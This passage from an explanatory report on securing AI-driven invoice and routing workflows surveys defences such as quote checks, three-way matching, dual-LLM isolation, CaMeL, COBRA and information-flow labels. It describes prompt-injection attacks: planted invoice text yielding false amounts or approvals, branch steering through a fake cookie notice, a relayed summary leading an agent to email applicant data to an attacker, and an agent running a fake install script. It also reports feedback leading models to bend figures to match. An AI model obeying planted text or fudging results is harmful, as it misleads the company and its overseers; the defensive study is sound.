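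A source check is most useful against invented values. If Noordvliet leaves the order number off an invoice and the model makes up "PO-7731", the invoice contains no genuine quote to support it. Code can then delete the value and send the invoice to review.

Wu and colleagues asked for an exact quote with every value and deleted any value whose quote failed the check. Across two models and five versions of the records, all the remaining values were correct in nine of ten runs, and 99.5% were correct in the other. But the models had been 97.8–100% correct without quotes, so the check had little room to improve accuracy. It deleted 61 fields, of which 53 had been correct, mostly because the model had shortened the quote or left part of it out. In the worst case, the share of facts recovered fell from 100% to 89.3%.

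An invoice workflow with the same results would send a clerk about seven correct values for every wrong one. Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by accepting quotes with gaps if every fragment appeared in the right order, and by prompting the model once more for important fields that still failed. On records not used to design these repairs, their strictest policy then blocked one correct set of fields instead of four. These figures may still be optimistic, because the researchers completed some of the quote rules after seeing the models' errors.

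Tables make quotes harder to verify. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) reports that 6–8% of the quotes a model gave from scientific papers had no close match in the PDF text. Without tables and figures, the share was 0.6–1.4%. Many of the failures may therefore come from converting tables to text. This is a concern for invoices because most of their important values are in tables.

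A system can also give a value's position on the page as evidence, which lets a reviewer see the value in context. Current systems are much better at finding the right page than the exact place on it. In the *ExtractBench* tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best system had an F1 score of 84.9% for giving the right value with the right page, but only 46.4% for giving the right value with the right words on that page. The general-purpose models and coding agents returned no positions by default. *ExStrucTiny* (2026) also found that a correct value does not reliably come with a correct location. A wrong position is therefore weak evidence that the value is wrong, and a workflow that rejected every value with a wrong position would create a lot of unnecessary work.

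Harikrishnan and colleagues had a small vision model search for the position of each value that Gemini 3 Flash had extracted. A second program then used the vision model's internal activity and other signals to estimate the probability that the value was right. Overall, 60% of the values matched the reference answers. Among the 45% of fields that scored at least 0.9, 94.5% matched, but people would have to check the other 55% of fields. The method worked less well on unfamiliar forms. On one set, accuracy was 77.2% across all fields and 81.9% among the 34% that the program accepted.

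### Real quotes for false values

Harikrishnan and colleagues also note that invented values were too rare in their data to study. If that is typical of current models, a source check works best against an error that seldom happens. The deposit of 4,840 euros passes the check because that figure is on the invoice.

Wu and colleagues saw the same kind of mistake. The test records gave 65 g as the limit for the array's response but did not give a threshold for aborting the test. One model entered 65 g as the abort threshold anyway, and the general quote check accepted it because the quote was genuine and contained the number. A rule requiring the quote for this field to mention aborting removed the value. An invoice workflow could likewise require the quote for the amount to contain "total due" and not "deposit", but somebody has to write such rules for each field and for different suppliers'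 wording.

Agand (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector*, tries to solve this with a general rule. After checking the quote, the program takes the name the model gave to the number, removes common words such as "net" and "total", and calculates what share of the remaining words appear in the source passage:

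```
overlap = words of the name found in the passage / words of the name
```

The check rejects the value if the overlap is below 0.30. This stops the model from attaching a real number to a name that the document never uses. It would not stop the model from confusing the deposit with the total, because a passage that contains both amounts also contains the words for both. The check in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* is better suited to this error because it looks for the expected label near the value.

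Checking quotes against the source also doesn't detect omissions. Wu and colleagues removed one of three test directions from a correct set of fields, and in another trial listed one aborted test run where there had been two. The source check passed both because every remaining value had a genuine quote. The yes/no field for changed bank details has a similar problem. If planted text makes the model answer "no", there is nothing to quote, because an invoice doesn't normally say that the bank details are unchanged.

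Planted values usually pass too. In Watson and colleagues' test with a false price of one cent, the planted text was part of the supplier's quote, so a search of the file would have found the price. If the text were hidden, a search of the visible page would not find the price, and that would expose the attack. But if Noordvliet states in visible text that the customer has cancelled part of the order and now owes 4,840 euros, the model can quote that sentence exactly as its evidence. A source check can show that the supplier wrote the figure, but not that the figure is true. Watson and colleagues conclude that workflows probably need several sources of truth to compare.

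### Three-way matching

Companies already made this kind of comparison when clerks read the invoices. In three-way matching, the accounts department compares an invoice with the buyer's purchase order and the goods receipt the warehouse wrote when the delivery arrived, neither of which Noordvliet can alter.

Suppose order PO-7731 is for four pumps at 4,600 euros each, including tax, and the warehouse has recorded four pumps. The company adds the quantity, the unit price and the bank account to its schema. Code then takes four steps:

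1. It looks up PO-7731 and confirms that the order is open and belongs to Noordvliet.
2. It compares the price per pump and the total on the invoice with the order.
3. It compares the number of pumps billed with the number received and not yet billed.
4. It compares the bank account with the one in the supplier file.

Any mismatch sends the invoice to review. Step 2 catches the deposit of 4,840 euros and the misread amount of 18.4, because neither is the price of four pumps. It also catches the claim about a cancelled order, unless the buyer really did change the order. Step 3 catches a second invoice for the same four pumps and an invoice for pumps that never arrived.

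Many companies let suppliers bill an order in parts. If the code in step 2 checked only that the total did not exceed the amount left on the order, it would accept 4,840 euros as a part payment.

Suppose a criminal gets into Noordvliet's email account and sends the company a copy of the genuine invoice with a different account number. The order, price, quantity and every quote match, so only step 4 detects a problem. The safest design is to always pay the account in the supplier file, and to treat a different number on the invoice as a reason to call Noordvliet on a phone number the company already had.

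False changes of bank details are an old kind of fraud. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) lists losses of $3 billion in 2025 from business email compromise, a category that includes them. That figure covers cases whether or not a language model read the emails. Losses on this scale are a good reason to protect the supplier file itself. If another workflow lets a model update that file from incoming emails, the sender can alter the bank details, so they are no longer a trusted record.

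### Where record matching fails

Records help only if the code reads the right fields. In an example from *TRACE* (2026), an AI agent processes an invoice for $45,000. The amount matches an approved purchase order, and the agent declares the three-way match satisfied. But the supplier's record requires the purchasing department to review its invoices, and the order shows that department's approval as pending. The agent ignores both because its written procedure sets an outdated review threshold of $50,000, while the current policy requires a review above $25,000.

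Records can also change after a check. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes a task in which an agent must match six invoices line by line and post only those that agree with the orders and goods receipts. In one version, the warehouse corrects a receipt because it has rejected some units, and an invoice that had matched no longer does. A workflow that holds invoices for 30 days should therefore repeat the match just before it pays.

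Code also has to find the right record, using an order number that comes from the invoice. Models are not reliable at linking documents on their own. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on turning sets of synthetic invoices, bank statements and contracts into bookkeeping entries. In one part of the tests, 52% of the entries with the right accounts and amount cited the wrong documents. Stronger instructions about citations reduced this by only 1.4 percentage points. An exact lookup in code is a better way to link documents, with a check that the order belongs to the supplier.

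In the same study, a program recalculated the balance sheet from the model's own entries and told the model where its balance sheet differed. The share of completely correct balance sheets rose by 30–33 percentage points for three families of models. However, smaller models became 13–52 points worse at identifying contradictions between the documents, possibly because the feedback encouraged them to make the figures agree. An invoice workflow should avoid that risk by sending mismatches to a person. If code told the model that the order was for 18,400 euros, the model could change its answer to 18,400, and nobody would learn that the supplier had billed a different amount.

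Wu and colleagues tested record matching directly, on a small scale, by introducing 16 errors into fields that the program used and comparing the fields with files exported from the measuring equipment. When either a valid quote or a second model's agreement was enough to accept a value, two errors got through, the missing test direction and the missing aborted run. Adding the comparison with the exported files stopped both. Requiring the two models to agree also stopped all 16, but these were isolated errors in one model's output. Two models that read the same false invoice could both accept it, while the purchase order would still contradict it.

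### An invoice tracker on n8n

The n8n template that sends ambiguous invoices to a person on Slack, number 7773, shows how a workflow can have many checks without a trusted record. Tang and colleagues describe it in a case study. A user uploads an invoice to Slack, software converts it to text, and Claude extracts the fields. Code then processes the answer:

1. It removes code fences, finds the JSON object and converts the numbers to a standard format.
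2. It looks for duplicates among the new invoices and sends those marked "drop" to an archive.
3. It searches a database in Notion, an online workspace, and compares the invoice with the records there.
4. The comparison produces a value called "next_action", which a switch uses to choose the branch.
5. If the case is ambiguous, a person on Slack records the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archives it.

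The model never updates the database directly, which is a strength. Tang and colleagues judge that the checks mainly target malformed, inconsistent, duplicate or ambiguous outputs, and do not fully verify that an output's meaning matches the original invoice.

In the deposit example, if the invoice is new, there is no duplicate or conflicting earlier record, so these steps would not necessarily make the case ambiguous. The database lookup could catch the error if somebody had entered the order in Notion beforehand. But if the records contain only the model's answers from earlier runs of the workflow, a total that it misreads every month would match the previous month's error.

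### When no trusted record exists

Sometimes the company lacks a record it needs to check a document. When a supplier is new, code can still check the price against the buyer's order and the quantity against the warehouse's count, but the company has no confirmed bank account for the supplier. It can confirm the account once, using contact details from a source other than the invoice, and check later invoices against it. Services bought without an order, such as an urgent repair, are harder to check, because somebody who saw the work has to confirm it.

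A complaint usually mixes claims the company can check with claims it can't. If a customer writes that a pump arrived broken, the company can check whether it sold the pump and when it delivered it, but it probably has no record of the pump's condition on arrival. A photograph would help a little, though it also comes from the customer. Some routing decisions don't depend on whether the customer's account is true. The email should go to the complaints department either way, but the truth matters if the next branch issues a refund.

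Job applications contain the most claims that the company can't check against its own data. An applicant may lie about having ten years of Python experience, and the model will still extract the claim correctly. The company can get independent evidence by testing the applicant or contacting a former employer, but doing this for every applicant would cost more than the automation saves. It could instead check only the applicants it is about to interview or hire.

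Comparing several documents from the same sender takes less work but is only a partial check. The system in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) compares what applicants enter in a form with the documents they attach. In a sample report, the form gives the invoice number as 2015/111, but the model extracted 2015/222 from the invoice, so the system flags the mismatch for manual confirmation. This can catch typing errors, extraction errors and careless lies, but not an applicant who puts the same false number in both places.

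Where no independent record exists, the workflow can at least keep claims separate from confirmed facts. If an applicant's years of experience are stored in a field called "experience_years", later steps can't distinguish a claim from a confirmed number. Storing the number in "experience_years_claimed" and leaving "experience_years_confirmed" empty shows that it is unconfirmed. Code can then use the claimed value to decide who gets a first interview, and require the confirmed value before the company makes an offer.

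## How can the workflow limit what a wrong answer does?

Some false values will pass every check because the company has no record that contradicts them or nobody thought of the right comparison. The company can limit the impact of these values, as David C advises, by deciding in advance what the program may do when the model's answer is wrong.

### The model proposes and code authorises

One way to do this is to treat the model's answer as a proposal and let ordinary code decide whether to carry it out. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Route Before Response*, tested a strict version of this rule on customer service at a financial institution. Their program, RouteBR, either sends a request to one of five services, such as account analysis or a protected operation, or stops. It works in four steps:

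1. A model reads the request and proposes a service and an object, usually an investment fund. It also ranks up to three services, with its proposal first. It doesn't see the rules or the customer's permissions.
2. Code checks that the service and the object are on the company's lists and fit together. If the answer is invalid, the model may correct the format once, without changing its choice. After a second failure, the program stops.
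3. Code looks up the current state, such as whether the customer has verified their identity, and finds the highest-priority rule that applies. That rule either allows the request or ends it in one of four ways: clarify, defer, hand off or reject.
4. If the rule allows the request but the model couldn't identify an object that the service needs, the program asks for clarification. Otherwise, it dispatches the request.

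If a rule blocks the model's first choice, RouteBR never tries the second. Trying each choice until one passed would give an attacker several attempts with one message. RouteBR also will not start if someone has configured it to dispatch requests after a failure.

Cao and colleagues compared RouteBR with a single model call that chose the whole route, with and without the same rules in the prompt. They used 200 ordinary cases and 40 pairs of cases. The cases in each pair had identical requests but differed in one fact about the state, so that one should go through and the other should stop.

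| System | Exact route, 200 cases | Pairs with both routes right | Sent on when it should have stopped | Stopped when it should have gone on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouteBR | 97.5% | 37 of 40 | 0 of 166 | 1 of 114 |
| One call with the rules | 95.5% | 40 of 40 | 1 of 166 | 2 of 114 |
| One call without the rules | 41.0% | 4 of 40 | 127 of 166 | 2 of 114 |

Without the rules, the model still picked the right service in 94.0% of the 200 cases, but it forwarded most of the requests that should have stopped. With the rules, a single call did about as well as RouteBR. The two-point difference on the ordinary cases could easily be due to chance (p = 0.344), and the single call did better on the pairs.

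These results therefore don't show that code routes ordinary requests more accurately. The better argument for code is that it can resist attacks. The study did not test this, as its scenarios imitate normal customer requests. If a customer falsely writes that a supervisor has granted permission, a model with the rules in its prompt may believe it. RouteBR reads the permission from the company's own system, so the customer's claim can't change it.

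The zero in the table partly results from the design, because the correct answers came from the same rules and state that RouteBR's code used. When the researchers bypassed the rules, the program forwarded all 40 paired requests that should have stopped.

A wrong proposal still goes through if the rules permit it. In all three pairs that RouteBR got wrong, the model confused account analysis with information lookup, and the program dispatched the wrong service. In the invoice workflow, code that checks only the supplier and the limit would likewise authorise the misread deposit of 4,840 euros.

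RouteBR's last rule allows any request that no earlier rule has stopped. That may suit a help desk, but it is risky for payments, because the builder would have to anticipate every reason not to pay.

### Passing on only numbers and fixed choices

In some workflows, a second model acts on what the first one extracted. Planted text can reach that second model through any free-text field, as in the earlier delivery note example. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes how to block this path by restricting the types of data that can pass between the two models.

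A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no control over actions. A privileged model chooses the actions and never sees the text. The quarantined model may pass the privileged model only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true/false values and items from a list the builder wrote in advance. The builder also has to limit how many values the quarantined model can send, because a long series of numbers could encode a message.

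They tested the design on three agents, using GPT-4o for the first two and GPT-5.2 for the third:

| Task | What the privileged model receives | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks that succeeded, undefended | Attacks that succeeded, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping online | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each product review | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
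| Scheduling meetings | Time slots from a fixed list | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | The type of bug, file numbers and line numbers | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence caused no measurable loss of performance in the first two tasks. Bug fixing got worse because the privileged model could no longer read the description of the problem, which often explains what the software should do. An invoice is probably closer to the scheduling task, since the next step mostly needs numbers and the names of known suppliers, while a complaint would lose more of the information needed to handle it.

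For the invoice, the quarantined model could return this object, with the supplier's number from the company's file in place of a name:

```json
{
  "supplier_id": 204,
  "amount": 18400,
  "order_number": 7731,
  "approved": true
}
```

Suppose the last field records whether somebody has already approved the purchase, and the invoice falsely says that the manager has. The false approval can get through this object because "true" is one of the field's two permitted values, even though no field can hold an instruction to ignore the payment rule. Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading facts from the attacks they defend against, so their 0% rates don't cover this case. The company should drop the field and look up the approval in its own system.

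### Six patterns for isolating untrusted text

Jacob and colleagues extend the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns, including this one, and applies them to ten case studies. The table adds what an attacker can still do under each pattern.

| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
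|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of several fixed actions and never sees the results | Trigger the wrong action, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted data | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Get the attacker's own document misjudged |
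| Dual LLM | A privileged model plans and acts, and a quarantined model without tools reads untrusted text | Falsify the values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program before any untrusted data arrives | Falsify the values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The program removes the user's text before the model writes its final answer | Influence anything the system derived from the text before removing it |

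Their common principle is that once a model has read untrusted input, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". An invoice workflow can't follow this literally, because an invoice is meant to trigger a payment, but the company can limit which payment it triggers.

The map-reduce pattern is the easiest to adopt. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must find this month's invoices among many files and email them to accounting. If one model reads all the files together, instructions hidden in one file could make the model send out other files. With map-reduce, a separate call reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. Malicious instructions in a file can then only get that file counted as an invoice, which an attacker could also do by sending a real invoice.

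The same approach helps with résumés. An applicant can still exaggerate their own experience, but can't make the model mark down everyone else. A company that puts 20 invoices or résumés into one prompt to save money gives up this protection.

### Fixing the plan before reading the document

CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) develops the code-then-execute pattern into a complete system. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a Python program for the task. When the program needs something from a document, it calls a quarantined model. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and can check security rules before each action. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), it also records who may read each value.

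A simplified program for the invoice might look like this:

```python
invoice = quarantined_model(pdf, fields)
if invoice.amount < 5000:
    pay(invoice.supplier, invoice.amount)
else:
    ask_manager(invoice)
```

Text in the PDF can't add a step to this program, such as changing the supplier file. But if the text makes the quarantined model return 4,840, the program pays without asking the manager. CaMeL's guarantee still holds, because the payment was one of the planned branches.

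In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. Such an agent needs many planned branches, for instance to close a cookie notice if one appears. In an attack they call "branch steering", the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent could follow a valid branch of its plan to the attacker's website.

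A business workflow with fixed branches already has much of what CaMeL guarantees, because the builder set the branches before any invoice arrived. CaMeL's plan adds more when a model decides which steps to take. For the invoice, CaMeL's record of where each value came from is more useful than its plan, because a rule could use that record to block any payment to an account number taken from an invoice.

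CaMeL also makes agents less capable. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on AssetOpsBench, where a coordinating agent delegates professional tasks to four others. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

They also found a security gap between agents that were each running CaMeL correctly. In one test, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the records, which contained planted text, and the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its instructions to a third agent. The third agent trusted everything in those instructions and also emailed the summary to the attacker.

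One solution is to send instructions and data separately, so that the receiving agent's planner never sees the data. On a benchmark of planted attacks, the attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with separate channels. The attacks were weak by current standards, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any of these defences. But the weakness also matters in ordinary workflows, where a builder who pastes one model's summary into another model's system message gives that summary the operator's authority.

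Other successors try to make the design less restrictive. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) points out that CaMeL's programs can't define their own functions. The paper's own system accepts ordinary Scala code and checks it before it runs. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the agent that reads untrusted data use tools, but restricts that agent's tool use once it has read the data.

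### Limits for each branch

*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents COBRA, the successor most relevant to routing, which is designed for agents that use websites and other online tools. It fixes the plan in advance and also gives every branch its own limits, such as which sites it may contact and which values it may send. A separate program checks each outgoing request against the current branch's limits. In the invoice workflow, the "pay" branch might be able to send money only to accounts in the supplier file, and only in amounts below 5,000 euros.

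Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark of branch steering attacks. Of the 74 attacks that all the systems could run, 67 (90.5%) succeeded against an ordinary agent and 65 (87.8%) against Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL. Fixing the plan in advance therefore did almost nothing to stop these attacks. COBRA stopped all 199 attacks in the full benchmark, including these 74. It blocked legitimate actions in 4 of 138 runs without an attack.

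A model drafts COBRA's limits from the user's request, which can introduce errors. In a check of 30 cases, the limits were right in 28, too strict in one and too permissive in one. The builder of a fixed workflow can avoid these drafting errors by writing the limits by hand.

When the user's request lacks a critical value and the plan has no trusted source for it, COBRA asks the user for it. The researchers tested this on 11 tasks, such as shipping an order to an address that the request didn't give. When a simulated user supplied the value, COBRA completed 10. When the user told it to use the record on file, it completed none and stopped safely each time. No attack succeeded in either case, but a company that expects its workflow to run unattended would have to deal with every stop.

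COBRA doesn't check whether the condition for a branch is true, and it doesn't count how often a branch runs. A false amount of 4,840 euros would still send an invoice to "pay". The limits would keep that payment small and restrict it to a known account, but they wouldn't detect 20 such payments in a row.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control is an older security technique that attaches a label to every piece of data and updates it whenever a program combines data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to AI agents in a system called FIDES. One label records whether the data is trusted:

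```
trusted   combined with trusted    =  trusted
trusted   combined with untrusted  =  untrusted
untrusted combined with untrusted  =  untrusted
```

Another label records who may see the data. A typical rule allows a consequential action only if everything that led to it is trusted. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formalizes the guarantee that changing untrusted data can't influence any value the system marks as trusted.

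In the invoice workflow, the extracted amount is untrusted, so the result of comparing it with the trusted 5,000-euro limit is also untrusted. A strict rule would therefore block every automatic payment based on that comparison.

The tests of FIDES show how much this can reduce performance. Costa and colleagues ran them on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks. The basic agent in the table puts everything it reads into one prompt, while FIDES hides untrusted data from the planning model unless the model requests it. All the figures are for GPT-4o on tasks without an attack.

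| Tasks | Basic agent, no rules | Basic agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In separate tests with planted text, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent without rules, and none succeeded against either agent with rules. The rules reduce the number of tasks completed, but the loss is smaller with better models. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Some of the loss is intentional, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as scheduling a transaction, and the rules are meant to stop the agent from following instructions in files.

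Costa and colleagues suggest an exception for answers that carry very little information. A workflow could let a true/false value from an untrusted email influence an action, because a single bit can't hold an instruction. This is reasonable for deciding whether an email contains a meeting request, but less reassuring for an invoice, because the choice between "pay" and "manager" is also a single bit. They also acknowledge that planted text can make the quarantined model return a wrong result, such as an empty summary.

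For payments, it is safer to take the important values from trusted records:

```python
order = orders[invoice.order_number]
pay(order.supplier_account, order.amount_due)
```

Here, the invoice only selects an order, and the company's records supply the account and the amount, so the sender can no longer invent either. Strict tracking would still label the payment untrusted, because the sender chose the order number. If code also confirms that the goods have arrived and the order is still unpaid, the worst result of a false order number is that the company pays a genuine debt early or out of turn.

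Another way to relax the strict rule is to let a person declare data trustworthy. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built this into PRUDENTIA, a successor to FIDES. If an email lists ten tasks that each need approval, a person can approve the ten actions one by one or declare the email trustworthy once. PRUDENTIA chooses between such options and takes the rules into account when planning, which reduced human interventions on AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

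The researchers counted how often the agent would need a person and assumed that the person would agree. Real reviewers make mistakes, and a mistaken endorsement has wider effects than a mistaken approval. If a clerk endorses a false invoice, every later step treats its contents as trusted.

### Access, spending and time

The designs above take work to build, but a company can add simpler limits to almost any workflow. The most basic is least privilege, which means giving each part of a system only the access it needs. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) point out in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* that agents typically run with full access to all their tools, even after reading an attacker's text. Their system moves untrusted data to a separate agent with fewer permissions and checks how sensitive operations use that data. On AgentDojo, it raised the share of tasks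 that agents completed securely from 27.84% to 55.67%.

In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find the installation guide for a program and follow it. The agent finds a fake guide and runs the attacker's script. Training the agent to obey only the user wouldn't help, because it is doing what the user asked. Running the agent without access to private files would at least limit the damage.

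In the invoice workflow, the step that calls the model needs to read the PDF and return four fields. It doesn't need the bank login or permission to edit the supplier file. The payment step needs the bank login, but it should be able to pay only accounts that someone else has entered. Ideally, the bank or accounting system enforces this restriction, so that a mistake in the workflow can't remove it. Cline's triage workflow didn't separate permissions between steps in this way.

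A spending cap limits what repeated errors can cost. If the only limit is 5,000 euros per invoice, a supplier can split a bill for 18,400 euros into four of 4,600, and each one qualifies for automatic payment. If the company also caps automatic payments at 10,000 euros per supplier in any 30 days, the first two bills go through, for a total of 9,200 euros, and the other two go to the manager. An attacker who can pose as 40 different suppliers could still get up to 400,000 euros, so the company also needs a cap on total automatic payments. In busy months, honest invoices will sometimes exceed these caps and have to wait for a manager.

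Delaying an action gives people and other systems time to catch a mistake. If an invoice is due in 30 days, the company gains little by paying it within seconds. It could schedule the payment and cancel it if the warehouse reports a missing delivery or the real supplier complains. The delay helps only if a person or system checks the payment before it goes out.

Actions that are easy to reverse need fewer safeguards. A clerk can move a misfiled ticket in seconds, and a draft email does no harm until someone sends it. Money is often hard to recover once the recipient has moved it on. Builders can often replace an action with a more reversible one, for example by archiving a record instead of deleting it. A mistaken rejection letter can be hard to reverse, because a good applicant may accept another job before anyone notices the error. Holding automatic rejections for a few days would give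 a recruiter time to check them.

### Logs that allow replay

When a company discovers a wrong payment, it needs to know why it happened and which other payments have the same problem. RouteBR's log is a good example to follow. For each request, it records the model's proposal, the result of every check, the rule that decided the outcome, and the versions of the rules and lists in use. An engineer can use the stored state to rerun an old proposal through the code and get the same decision without calling the model. Cao and colleagues kept such records for all 1,960 test runs in their study.

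Suppose the company finds that its code accepted 18.4 as the amount on an invoice for 18.400,00 euros. It adds a check that compares the total with the order, runs the past year's proposals through the new code, and gives a clerk a list of the payments that the new code would have stopped. The company can also run past proposals through the code before it changes a rule, to see how many legitimate invoices the change would send to review.

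To check whether the model read an invoice correctly, the company also has to keep the original file, the text that the converter produced and the exact prompt, because replaying the code starts from the answer the model returned. Running the model again may give a different answer, especially if the provider has updated it, so the stored answer is the only reliable record of what the workflow acted on. These logs contain bank details and personal data, so the company should limit access to them. They may also contain planted text, so a model that summarises them should not be able to take actions.

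### More evidence for riskier branches

The workflow doesn't need equal confidence in every branch. Sending an invoice to a clerk needs no evidence at all, while paying it automatically should need a lot. The code can start from "review" and leave it only when it has positive reasons:

```
route = "review"
if all required fields are present
   and the supplier is in the supplier file
   and the order, the price and the delivery match:
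       if amount < 5000 and the payment stays within the caps:
           route = "pay"
       else:
           route = "manager"
```

This reverses RouteBR's default. A missing amount or an unknown supplier leaves the invoice in review, and so does a timeout if the program catches the error. The builder doesn't have to foresee every kind of failure, because "pay" requires every condition to be true.

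A useful rule is to let unverified text make the treatment stricter but not more lenient. If an invoice mentions new bank details, the code can send it to a clerk for that reason alone, but it should ignore a statement in the invoice that the manager has approved it. Similarly, a customer who reports an injury can get an urgent call without proof, but a refund should require at least a matching order.

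The "reject" branch also needs evidence, even though it releases no money. It returns the invoice without human review, so a wrong rejection delays payment to an honest supplier. In the code above, only the clerk can reject an invoice.

Each extra condition sends more honest invoices to review. If four checks each fail on 2% of honest invoices, they add up to 8% to the clerk's queue. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a review costs 3 euros of a clerk's time and would catch a wrong payment of 4,900 euros that the company couldn't recover:

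```
break-even chance of a wrong payment = 3 / 4,900 ≈ 0.06%
```

On these assumptions, the review pays for itself if more than about one in 1,600 such invoices would otherwise lead to a wrong payment. For a 60-euro invoice, the break-even chance is 5%. The company could therefore reasonably pay small bills on weaker evidence, as long as the caps prevent anyone from sending hundreds of them.
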